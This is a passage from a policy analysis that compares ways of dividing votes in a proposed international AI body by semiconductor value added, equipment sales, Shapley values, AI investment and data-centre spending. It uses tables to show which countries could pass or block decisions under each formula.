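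In the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that goes into these stacks, prices can rise much faster than the quantity sold. iFeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports from Counterpoint's data that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times as high as a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. If votes followed all DRAM revenue, South Korea's share would have risen from 63% in the second quarter to 67% in the third, enough to pass two-thirds decisions alone. China would have had 9%, from its memory maker CXMT.

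There is some justification for counting scarcity, since a country that controls a bottleneck does have influence. But it would give a government that wanted more votes a reason to delay new memory factories. Counting gigabytes instead of money would remove that incentive, though it would leave no obvious way to add memory to wafers and packaging, which is the reason for using money.

### Votes by equipment sales

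ASML gets no share in a count of components because the price of a wafer or memory chip already includes the cost of its machines. An agency could count equipment sales directly. The table assigns these sales according to where each company has its headquarters, using Tung's lists of the largest equipment makers.

| Member | Top 20 companies, 2024 | Top 10 companies, third quarter of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
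| United States | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Japan | 26.9% | 24.1% |
| Netherlands | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| China | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Singapore | 0.7% | 0% |

On either list, the Netherlands could block decisions that need 75% of the vote. Japan could do so only on the longer list, because many of its companies are too small for the top ten. Tung's total for Japan in 2024 is 20.8%, but it leaves out Advantest and Screen, two Japanese companies on his list. Including them brings Japan's total above 25%.

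If only lithography machines counted, the Netherlands would have 79% of the votes and Japan 17%, by CSET's figures for 2024. The Netherlands could pass everything except decisions that need 85%, which Japan could block. A country's share can depend heavily on ownership, because CSET's update follows the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* in assigning each company to the country of its ultimate parent. China shares first place in dry stripping machines, which remove leftover photoresist, largely because a Beijing investor bought the American company Mattson in 2016.

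South Korea and Taiwan would have almost no votes under an equipment formula, even though they are among the biggest buyers of the machines. Both seem very unlikely to agree to it.

### Votes by value added

Value added avoids counting the same money several times. When Nvidia pays TSMC and TSMC pays ASML, each company is credited only with what it adds to the inputs it bought. A country's vote share is then an average of its market shares in every segment of the industry, weighted by the value that each segment adds:

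vote share of country *i* = *w*₁ × *m*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂ × *m*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₖ × *m*ᵢₖ

Here *w* is a segment's share of total value added, *m* is the country's share of that segment, and *k* is the number of segments. For 2019, Khan and colleagues gave fabrication a weight of 38.4%, design 29.8%, fab tools 14.9%, and packaging and testing 9.6%. Silicon wafers, packaging tools, design software and licensed circuit designs make up the remaining 7.3%. Japan, for example, had 29% of the fab tools segment, which adds 4.3 points. Its machines and silicon wafers account for 6.8 of its 14 points.

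The Semiconductor Industry Association has newer figures, for 2022, but it assigns design, equipment and materials to the company's home country, and fabs and packaging plants to the country where they are located. CSET assigned all of these by company headquarters.

The last column of the table tests the effect of the rule. It keeps the 2019 weights and the 2019 shares of design, tools and silicon, but divides fabrication and packaging by the location of plants in 2022.

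| Member | 2019, by headquarters | 2022, mixed rule | 2019 weights, plants by location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 39% | 38% | 27% |
| South Korea | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Japan | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Taiwan | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| Europe (EU in 2022) | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| China | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| All others | 2% | 5% | 6% |

The American share hardly changes between 2019 and 2022, partly by coincidence, because two differences in method offset each other. Counting fabs by location greatly lowers the American share, since the United States had 33% of fabrication by company headquarters but only 10% by location. The 2022 study offsets this by giving design a weight of 56%, nearly double CSET's. With CSET's weights and plants counted by location, the United States falls to 27% and can no longer block two-thirds decisions alone. Japan could then block decisions that need 85%, and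 China would be about a percentage point short of doing so. China's rise from 6% to 11% is therefore not good evidence that its industry doubled in importance in three years.

Under the 2022 figures, only the United States could block anything alone, and it would need two other large members to pass even an ordinary decision. Any two of South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the EU and China could block a decision that needs 85% of the votes, and it would take three of them to block one that needs 75%. Votes would be divided far more evenly than they would be by computing power or AI chip fabrication, and several governments might prefer this measure for that reason. The figures cover the whole chip industry, including chips for cars and phones.

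The figures count the Netherlands as part of Europe, but two calculations put its share between 3.1% and 4.4%. It has about a quarter of equipment sales, worth 3.1 points with the 2022 weights and 4.4 with those of 2019. ChipNL CC, a Dutch industry body, puts the country at about a third of Europe's chip industry and 5% of the world market. A third of Europe's 11% would be 3.6%. The Netherlands therefore gains some share compared with a division by component cost, and Japan gains much more. But equipment has a weight of only 12% in the 2022 figures, so even a country that made every chip machine in the world wouldn't get enough votes from equipment alone to block a decision that requires 85%.

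An agency could instead divide votes by chip sales, for which data are more recent and easier to collect. American companies made 50.4% of sales in 2024, South Korean companies 21.1%, European companies 9.2% and Japanese companies 8.2%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025), so the United States would have a narrow majority. But sales figures count a chip's whole price as the seller's, including whatever the seller paid for fabrication in Taiwan.

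### What an irreplaceable supplier contributes

The Dutch government could object that 3% to 5% of the votes is absurdly low. Without ASML, nobody could replace the machines that make leading AI chips or add new ones, so the value of its work is far greater than its revenue. The same is true of Japanese photoresists and American design software, which has a weight of only 1.5% in CSET's figures.

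The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, turns this argument into a number. Suppose that members join a group one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever the group can produce once it has joined and couldn't before. The credit depends on the order of joining, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of member *i* = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(earlier members and *i*) − *v*(earlier members)]

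Here *n* is the number of members and *v* is a group's output as a fraction of what all members can produce together.

Suppose five countries are each indispensable: the United States for design software, Taiwan for logic and packaging, the Netherlands for lithography, Japan for photoresists and South Korea for memory. Any four of them produce nothing without the fifth, so the last to join gets all the credit. Each country comes last in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20%.

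If each of the five members had 20% of the votes, any three could pass an ordinary decision. A threshold of two-thirds or 75% would require four members, and a threshold of 85% would require all five. Compared with a division by value added, the United States' share would fall from 38% to 20%, and the Netherlands' share would at least quadruple.

Now suppose the United States could also make all the memory that South Korea makes. A group that includes the United States then doesn't need South Korea, and a group without the United States can't produce anything. South Korea adds nothing to any group, so its value is zero. The other four members get exactly 25% each, so no single member could block a decision that needs 75% of the votes.

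South Korea loses its entire share here because its competitor is indispensable for another reason. If the competitor were a sixth country with nothing else to offer, South Korea would get credit when it joined after the four indispensable members but before the competitor. That happens in 24 of the 720 possible joining orders, so South Korea and its competitor would have 3.3% each and the other four members 23.3% each. In both cases, South Korea's factories produce as much as before.

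The result also depends on which countries count as essential. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. If that made China essential, six countries would each have 16.7% of the votes, and each could still block a decision that needed 85%. Forethought also counts Germany among the essential chip countries. With seven members at 14.3% each, no member could block such a decision alone. Austria could then argue for a place because EV Group had 83% of the market for machines that bond and align wafers, although Lin considers this a less strategic bottleneck. Every member would have a reason to argue that its own monopoly was essential and that other countries' monopolies could be replaced.

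### Quantities and time

The calculation so far assumes that a country either can or can't replace memory, but Micron already makes part of what is needed. With 21% of the supply, the four countries other than South Korea could keep producing about 21% of the AI chips if they used the same amount of memory per chip.

The other four can produce 21% of the output without South Korea, so the Shapley values divide that part equally among them. The remaining 79% needs all five, so all five share it equally. South Korea gets 79% / 5 = 15.8%, and each of the others gets 21% / 4 + 79% / 5 = 21.05%.

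| Member | Value added, 2022 | All five indispensable | US can replace all Korean memory | Micron supplies 21% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 38% | 20% | 25% | 21.05% |
| Taiwan | 11% | 20% | 25% | 21.05% |
| Japan | 12% | 20% | 25% | 21.05% |
| Netherlands | About 3% to 5% | 20% | 25% | 21.05% |
| South Korea | 12% | 20% | 0% | 15.8% |

Whether Micron's output counts as American or Taiwanese makes no difference, because both countries are indispensable either way. South Korea keeps its veto over decisions that need 85% of the vote unless the other four can supply at least a quarter of the memory. Micron is trying to reach that share. Tung reports that its monthly capacity for high-bandwidth memory is growing from about 55,000 wafers in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026. But the Korean companies are growing too, and Micron's share of revenue has fallen.

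Replacing the rest of South Korea's output would take years. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and Counterpoint expects most major new memory factories to open only in 2028, iFeng reports. South Korea is therefore nearly indispensable for chips companies want next year, but much less so for chips in the 2030s.

The Netherlands is in the opposite position. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, fabs could keep using their existing ones for as long as they could maintain them, so production would stop growing long before it stopped altogether. The Dutch contribution to chip output is therefore small for next year but could be very large for the early 2030s. A treaty that used Shapley values would have to specify which year's output it meant, and South Korea and the Netherlands would want different years.

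Substitutes are also improving. Chinese tools made up about 35% of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. In lithography, however, CSET found that China's leading company had only 4% of the market even for an older type of machine. China's progress in other equipment will gradually weaken the claims of American and Japanese toolmakers, but ASML's claim looks safe for now.

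The idea behind the Shapley value seems right, since the Netherlands clearly matters more than 3% to 5% suggests. But it is impractical as a voting formula, because the agency would have to estimate what every possible group of members could produce in a situation that has never occurred. Five members can form 31 groups, and 30 members can form more than a billion. Forethought's project handles the same problem more crudely, by counting the Netherlands as one founder, however few votes it has, when founders have to consent to a major decision.

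## Votes by AI investment

Investment is easier to measure than irreplaceability, because investors and listed companies publish many of their figures. But "AI investment" can mean private funding of AI companies, spending on data centres and chips, or public money, and votes would divide very differently depending on which is counted.

If votes were divided by private funding in 2025, the United States would have 83% and China less than 4%. If they were divided by data-centre spending in 2026, the United States would have about 67% and China about 14%, and both shares are close to a threshold. The main index of public money leaves out both countries, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have nearly two-thirds of its total.

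### Counting the same dollar twice

Private funding is the money investors pay for a stake in a company such as OpenAI. Data-centre spending covers buildings, power equipment and chips, and companies report it as capital expenditure. Public money includes grants, government contracts and investments by state-owned funds.

Suppose a state fund in Abu Dhabi invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI pays the money to Oracle for computing power, and Oracle spends it on a data centre in Texas. Adding the three measures together would count the same $10 billion three times, for a total of $30 billion, with $10 billion credited to the UAE and $20 billion to the United States.

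Real deals look much like this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, lists a five-year, $300 billion contract for Oracle to provide OpenAI with computing power from 2027. It also lists Stargate, a venture to build American data centres for $100 billion to $500 billion. Stargate's partners include the Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state. To remove the double counting, an agency would have to follow each dollar from the investor to the chip, and companies don't publish enough information to do that.

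Some published totals also include mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company and add little to what it can build. They made up $214.4 billion of the $581.7 billion in corporate AI investment that Stanford HAI reports for 2025. The $344.7 billion of private funding is a better basis for votes.

### Private funding

The table uses Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, which come from the data company Quid. They cover venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Each investment counts toward the country where the company is based.

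| Member | Private AI funding, 2025 (billions) | Vote share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $285.9 | 82.9% |
| China | $12.4 | 3.6% |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 | 1.7% |
| France | $4.4 | 1.3% |
| Canada | $4.3 | 1.2% |
| India | $4.1 | 1.2% |
| Germany | $3.9 | 1.1% |
| Israel | $3.6 | 1.0% |
| Australia | $2.5 | 0.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | $2.0 | 0.6% |
| Singapore | $1.8 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | $1.8 | 0.5% |
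| Belgium and Sweden | $2.2 | 0.6% |
| Japan | $1.1 | 0.3% |
| All others, including the UAE | $8.8 | 2.6% |

The United States can pass anything alone except decisions that need 85% of the votes. For those it needs about two more percentage points, which it can get from China or from any two of the United Kingdom, France, Canada, India, Germany and Israel. The other countries can't block anything without China, because together they have only 13.5% of the votes. The UAE has less than 0.3%, because its companies raised less than Sweden's.

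California's companies raised $218 billion, or 63% of the world total, which would be enough on its own to give the United States the votes to pass ordinary decisions. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times as much as all of China's AI companies raised. Funding became even more concentrated in early 2026. According to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised 67.3% of the world's AI venture funding in the first quarter. Funding for those three companies would have given the United States enough votes to pass two-thirds decisions.

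### The company's country or the investor's

An agency could instead credit investment to the country the money comes from. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives figures both for where the money comes from and for where it goes. They cover only venture capital, so the world total is lower, at $258.7 billion.

| Member | By company's country | By investor's country |
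| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 75.0% | 55.7% |
| European Union | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| China | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| United Kingdom | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| All others | 8.2% | 20.8% |

If votes are divided by the investor's country, the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, but the other members can block decisions that need two-thirds of the votes if they vote together. The second column leaves out about $36 billion for which the OECD couldn't identify the investor's country. Even if all of it came from American investors, the United States would have 62% of the votes, which is still less than two-thirds.

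When investment is counted by company, the United States has almost exactly 75% of the votes. Its share is $194 billion out of $258.7 billion, or 74.99%, but these figures are rounded, so it is unclear whether the United States could pass a decision requiring 75% of the votes alone.

The investor figures are less reliable than they look. When investors from several countries join a deal, the OECD splits the amount equally between the countries. If Americans put $9.9 billion into a company and a fund in Singapore puts in $0.1 billion, the OECD credits each country with $5 billion. This probably understates the American share, since foreigners join many large American funding rounds. Tax rules also distort the figures. Investors in the Cayman Islands account for about 2% of the money, a larger share than Germany has in the private funding table.

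The British share could also easily change. Three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of what British AI companies received in 2025. Stanford HAI's figure for all private AI funding in the United Kingdom is less than the OECD's $13.8 billion for venture capital alone. The two databases evidently count different companies or deals, and a treaty would have to name one.

### What private funding misses in China

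Estimates of China's private AI funding in 2025 range from $6 billion, from the investment bank CICC, to $13.9 billion, from the OECD. China would not have a veto under any of these estimates, but they all leave out most of the money that the Chinese state and China's largest companies put into AI.

The Chinese state invests largely through government guidance funds, which are supposed to both make a profit and serve industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China's companies raised $131.8 billion in private funding between 2013 and 2025. If both amounts count, China has about 24% of the world total and can block decisions that need 85%. The United States' share then falls below 60%, so it can no longer pass two-thirds decisions alone.

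That calculation favors China because it combines figures from different periods and includes no other government's funds. It may also count some of the state money twice, since ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest rounds, which may already be in the private figures.

CICC estimated combined private and state spending "in recent years" at $165 billion for China and $563 billion for the United States, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), which doesn't give the exact period. If all other countries had 13.5% of the votes, as they do when votes are based on private funding alone, China would have 19.6%, enough to veto decisions that require 85%.

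State money would matter much less if the agency counted only investment made in 2025. China would then need more than $46 billion in state investment to pass 15%, and that is about a quarter of what the guidance funds invested in AI over 24 years. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies, but a third of that would have had to reach AI companies within the year for China to pass 15%.

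Large companies' internal spending makes a bigger difference. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. That six-month total of about $17.6 billion is more than investors put into all of China's AI companies in 2025. Private funding data exclude this spending, though not all of it pays for AI.

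Private investment figures miss a lot elsewhere too. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of all kinds in the European Union may have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times global AI venture capital that year.

### Spending on data centres and chips

According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. In *China's AI financing gap*, Stan (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). The table rounds "almost $1 trillion" to $1 trillion.

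| Member | Spending by its companies, 2026 (billions) | Vote share | Can pass alone at | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $670 | 67.0% | More than half, two-thirds | All four thresholds |
| China | $139 | 13.9% | None | None |
| All others | $191 | 19.1% | Not one member | Unknown |

The American share is a third of a percentage point above two-thirds. It is probably higher, because the $670 billion leaves out smaller American companies and the world total is slightly below $1 trillion. China would have a veto at the 85% threshold if the world total were below about $927 billion.

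American plans may also have grown since the Carnegie paper came out in June. Rhodium puts China's spending at 15% to 20% of the American level, which implies that the United States is spending between $695 billion and $927 billion. If the others' spending stays at $191 billion, the American share would be 68% to 74% and China's 11% to 14%. The United States still couldn't by itself pass decisions that need 75% of the votes, and China still couldn't block anything.

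Forecasts for China have changed more. The Bamboo Works reports that in late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026. That is half Rhodium's figure, although the two may not cover the same companies. With $70 billion, China would have only 7.5% of the votes.

As with votes by component cost, higher prices bring more votes. Alibaba attributes part of its investment increase to more expensive chip components. Investment plans can also shrink. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to cut its long-term investment.

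### Where companies build

The $670 billion counts as American wherever the companies build. Nobody seems to publish data-centre spending by place of construction, but some announcements show how votes would shift if it were counted that way. Stanford HAI lists plans by Microsoft to invest $17.5 billion in India, by Amazon to invest more than $35 billion there by 2030, and by Google to invest $6.4 billion in Germany between 2026 and 2029. Spread over five years, the Indian investments would come to about $10.5 billion a year, or 1% of world spending. That would be a large gain for India, which has 1.2% of private funding. The United States would lose only a small part of its share, but enough to fall below two-thirds unless other spending at home made up for it.

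Some American allies would have little AI investment to count towards their votes. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI chip clusters in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

The capacity of each country's data centres is the closest substitute for spending by location. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites International Energy Agency estimates that the United States had 52 gigawatts and China 28 at the end of 2025, and that they will have 100 and 67 in 2030. The table compares the two countries' votes under each measure in an agency with no other members.

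| What counts | United States | China | China can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending by companies, 2026 | 82.8% | 17.2% | 85% |
| Data-centre capacity in the country, end of 2025 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% |
| Expected growth in capacity, 2025 to 2030 | 55.2% | 44.8% | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% |

China's larger share of capacity probably comes from counting data centres without AI chips, and has little to do with who owns the buildings. A gigawatt of ordinary servers costs far less than a gigawatt of Nvidia's latest processors, so an agency that wants to measure AI investment should count dollars, even if it can assign them only by company.

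Allocating votes by where AI investment is located would also favour countries that issue permits quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that speed matters more to a data centre's returns than electricity prices or tax incentives, and they rank the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations.

### Public money

By June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had listed 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries to build AI infrastructure, models and datasets. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%.

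| Members | Share of disclosed investment | What they can do if they vote together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE and Japan | Nearly two-thirds | Pass ordinary decisions, block at all four thresholds |
| The next eight countries | About 25% | Block at 85%, perhaps at 75% |
| All other countries | About 10% | Nothing |
| United States and China | Not in the index | No votes |

The UAE and Japan together hold nearly two-thirds of the votes. The larger of the two must therefore hold about a third or more, so it can block on its own any decision that needs 75% or 85%. If their combined share is even slightly below two-thirds, the remaining countries can together narrowly block a two-thirds decision that both want. The UAE and Japan have less than 1% of private funding between them.

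The index was not made for allocating votes. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China because its main purpose is to track other countries. A project counts only if it has material government support, which can be money, land or tax credits, and any infrastructure must be in the country or its region. The totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so the UAE and Japan may not yet have paid much of what they promised. Planned Gulf data centres cause the same problem for votes based on computing power.

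Counting projects would spread the votes much more evenly. India has the most projects, 11, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). That would give it 6% of the votes, and no country could block a decision alone. But a model or dataset needs only $250,000 of public money to count as a project, so governments could buy votes very cheaply by splitting their programmes into smaller projects.

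The obvious remedy is to add the United States and China, but their figures measure different things. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, and $3.7 billion in Europe. For Japan, Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map* gives an AI budget of $7.9 billion at the industry ministry for fiscal 2026. (This is an unsigned online list and a weak source. It assigns $3.54 billion to the Stargate UAE cluster, while CNAS gives the same amount for a different project, a government cloud in Abu Dhabi.)

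| Member | What the figure covers | Billions | Vote share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Guidance funds' AI investments, 2000–2023 | $184 | 83.8% |
| United States | Contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $20.4 | 9.3% |
| Japan | One ministry's budget, fiscal 2026 | $7.9 | 3.6% |
| Europe | Contracts, 2013–2024 | $3.7 | 1.7% |
| UAE | One cloud project | $3.54 | 1.6% |

With these votes, China could pass any decision except those that need 85%, and the United States couldn't block anything alone. No government should accept this division, because the table compares 24 years of Chinese share purchases with one year of a Japanese budget and a single Emirati project. But the table does show how much the result depends on whether state funds count, since China would have no votes without the guidance funds.

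The Gulf's position depends on the same question. The Emirati government doesn't publish a figure for total AI investment, but ocpl, in *United Arab Emirates*, estimates it at between tens of billions and the low hundreds of billions of dollars. MGX alone expects to reach $100 billion in assets. If $100 billion replaced the $3.54 billion, the UAE would have 31.6% of the votes and could block decisions that need 75%. China would drop to 58.2% and could pass only ordinary decisions on its own.

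Much of this money goes abroad, as in Stargate, and would count as private funding or data-centre spending in the United States. The other Gulf funds invest similarly. NYU DRI's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* reports that Kuwait's fund joined a partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft that aims to invest up to $100 billion, and that Qatar's fund closed a $20 billion joint venture. A treaty would have to specify each government's own contribution, or Kuwait could claim votes for Microsoft's money. Forethought's design avoids this problem because it allocates votes by equity in the project itself.

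### One year or several

The choice of period matters most for private funding, because so much of it is recent. The world's AI companies raised $858.9 billion between 2021 and 2025, 40% of it in 2025. Stanford HAI doesn't give five-year totals for individual countries, so those in the table are estimates. The 2024 figures are calculated from the published growth rates, and the 2021–2023 figures are based on the assumption that each country's share in those years equalled its average for 2013–2023.

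| Period and source | United States | China | US can pass alone at | China can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, Stanford HAI | 82.9% | 3.6% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% | None |
| 2024, Stanford HAI | About 72.5% | About 6% | More than half, two-thirds | None |
| 2021–2025, estimate | About 70% | About 10% | More than half, two-thirds | None |
| 2012–2024, OECD venture capital | About 54% | About 25% | More than half | 85%, perhaps 75% |

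Counting investment over five years nearly triples China's share but doesn't give it a veto. China would exceed 15% only if it had raised almost all of its private funding since 2013 in the last five years.

Over the longest period, 2012 to 2024, MUFG's chart shows $598 billion of venture capital for American AI companies and $276 billion for Chinese ones. If countries missing from the chart had 8% of the total, as the table assumes, China would have 24.9% of the votes, just short of a veto under a 75% majority rule. Adding 2025 would lower China's share to about 21%.

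Part of this difference comes from the database. China's total in the OECD data is more than twice what Stanford HAI reports for 2013–2025. The OECD counts many self-driving and transport companies, which raised $147.4 billion worldwide between 2012 and 2022, nearly all of it in the United States and China. If votes were based on the longest period, China would owe some of its votes to a boom in self-driving cars that has since faded.

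Counting only a single year's investment has the opposite fault. The Asia Business Daily's *72% of AI Venture Capital Goes to the U.S* (2025) reports that the American share in the OECD's figures rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 72.0% in the first nine months of 2025. It reached 75% for the full year. An agency that used annual figures would have given the United States enough votes to pass two-thirds decisions alone because of one good year for fundraising. Five years seems a reasonable compromise, though countries would still get votes for investment in companies that had since failed.

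### Market or purchasing-power exchange rates

Rhodium's figures imply a market rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. A purchasing-power rate, which is based on what money buys in each country, would value the yuan more highly and increase China's share, because many goods and services are cheaper in China. The right rate for data centres is unknown, so the table uses several to convert the 932 billion yuan of Chinese spending in 2026. Other countries' dollar figures stay the same.

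| Yuan per dollar | China | United States | China can block alone at | US can pass alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7 (market rate) | 13.9% | 67.0% | None | More than half, two-thirds |
| 5 | 17.8% | 64.0% | 85% | More than half |
| 4 | 21.3% | 61.2% | 85% | More than half |
| 3 | 26.5% | 57.2% | 75%, 85% | More than half |

China gets a veto if the rate is below about 6.1. If American spending is at the top of Rhodium's range, China gets a veto only if the rate is below 4.7.

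A full purchasing-power adjustment would overstate China's share, because most of the money buys computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out. Only the rest, such as construction and labour, is cheaper in China. If the rest makes up a quarter of the spending and costs half as much there, China's share is 16.8%, still enough for a veto.

Vote shares based on private funding change much less. Counting China's $12.4 billion at twice its value would raise its share to only 7%, and the United States could still alone pass decisions that require 75% of the votes.

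Market exchange rates can also change the number of votes a country gets. CNAS converts each budget at the rate for the month of its announcement, so two equal yen budgets announced in different months can give Japan different numbers of votes. If votes were based on data-centre spending, a rise of only about 4% in the yuan against the dollar would end the United States' two-thirds majority, and a rise of about 9% would give China a veto at the 85% threshold, even if neither country built anything more.

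## Which countries could block decisions under each formula

Under seven of the ten main formulas, the United States by itself could block decisions that need 85% of the vote. China could do so under only one, the count of all wafers.

Which countries could block the United States also depends on the formula. If votes follow computing power or investment, no group can block it at the 75% threshold without China. If votes follow the value each country adds to chips, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan can block it together. If votes follow sales of chip-making machines, either Japan or the Netherlands can block it alone.

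### The ten distributions

The table gives the main shares in percent. The compute shares come from Epoch AI, and the three fabrication rows from SEMI, the OECD and WireScreen. Figures for component costs come from Epoch AI and Counterpoint, those for equipment sales from Tung's lists, and those for value added from the Semiconductor Industry Association. Figures for private funding come from Stanford HAI, and those for data-centre spending from Rhodium and from Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. A dash means that "Others" includes the country.

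| Formula and date | US | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted compute, 2022–2026 | 72 | 10 | – | – | – | – | 18 |
| Owned compute, end of 2025 | 80 | 5 | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Private AI funding, 2025 | 82.9 | 3.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 12.7 |
| Data-centre spending, 2026 | 67.0 | 13.9 | – | – | – | – | 19.1 |
| All wafers, 2025 | 9.5 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 13.9 | – | 13.4 |
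| Advanced logic, September 2025 | 24.3 | 11.3 | 44.8 | 11.3 | – | – | 8.3 |
| AI chip fabrication, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component cost, late 2025 | 14.5 | 0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip equipment sales, 2024 | 43.3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 0.7 |
| Value added, 2022 | 38 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | – | 16 |

The component row assigns votes by where companies are headquartered and leaves out the auxiliary components. In the row for all wafers, the American figure covers all of the Americas, and the others are Europe and the Middle East combined (8.0%) and Southeast Asia (5.3%). In the last row, the European Union accounts for 11 of the 16 points held by the others.

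Anyone can work out from these shares who passes and who blocks:

1. Compare the largest share with the threshold. If it is high enough, that member passes decisions alone.
2. Subtract the threshold from 100. A member with more than the remainder blocks alone, though exactly 50 is enough where decisions need more than half.
3. Set the largest member aside and add up the other shares, starting with the biggest, until the total is enough to block. The members counted so far are a smallest blocking coalition, though others of the same size may exist.
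4. If the total of all the other shares is still too low, nobody can block without the largest member.

When votes are divided by value added and decisions need a two-thirds majority, blocking one takes about 33.3% of the votes. South Korea and Japan together hold 24%, which is too little. Adding Taiwan brings the total to 35%, so the smallest coalition that could block a decision without the United States has three members.

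| Formula | Can pass alone at | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted compute | US: more than half, two-thirds | US: all four |
| Owned compute | US: more than half, two-thirds, 75% | US: all four |
| Private AI funding | US: more than half, two-thirds, 75% | US: all four |
| Data-centre spending | US: more than half, two-thirds | US: all four |
| All wafers | Nobody | China: 75%, 85%. Taiwan and South Korea: 85% |
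| Advanced logic | Nobody | Taiwan: two-thirds, 75%, 85%. US: 85% |
| AI chip fabrication | Taiwan: all four | Taiwan: all four |
| Component cost | South Korea: more than half | South Korea: all four. Taiwan: 75%, 85% |
| Chip equipment sales | Nobody | US: two-thirds, 75%, 85%. Japan and the Netherlands: 75%, 85% |
| Value added | Nobody | US: two-thirds, 75%, 85% |

The next table shows the smallest coalition that can block a decision without the largest member, named in brackets. Where the data group the smaller countries together, the table shows how many points the coalition needs from them.

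| Formula | More than half | Two-thirds | 75% | 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted compute (US) | None | None | China and over 15 of the others' 18 points | China and over 5 points |
| Owned compute (US) | None | None | None | China and about 10 of the others' 15 points |
| Private AI funding (US) | None | None | None | China and over 11.4 of the others' 13.5 points |
| Data-centre spending (US) | None | None | China and over 11.1 of the others' 19.1 points | China and over 1.1 points |
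| All wafers (China) | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and one more | Taiwan, South Korea and one more | Taiwan and South Korea | Taiwan or South Korea |
| Advanced logic (Taiwan) | US, South Korea, China and 3.1 of the others' 8.3 points | US with South Korea or China | US with South Korea or China | US |
| AI chip fabrication (Taiwan) | None | None | None | None |
| Component cost (South Korea) | None | Taiwan and US | Taiwan | Taiwan |
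| Chip equipment sales (US) | Japan and Netherlands | Japan and Netherlands | Japan or Netherlands | Japan or Netherlands |
| Value added (US) | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, EU and China | Three of those five, including South Korea or Japan | Any three of those five | Any two of those five |

If votes are divided by hosted compute, all the other countries together can't block a decision the United States supports when the threshold is two-thirds, but they can when it is 75%. At the higher threshold, the United States therefore needs support from at least one other country to pass a decision. If votes are divided by owned compute or private funding, raising the threshold to 75% makes no difference, because the American share is already above that.

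Several of these results could easily change with better data. If votes follow data-centre spending, the countries outside the United States are together a third of a percentage point short of blocking two-thirds decisions. If votes follow the wafer count, Taiwan and South Korea together are a tenth of a point short.

### South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states

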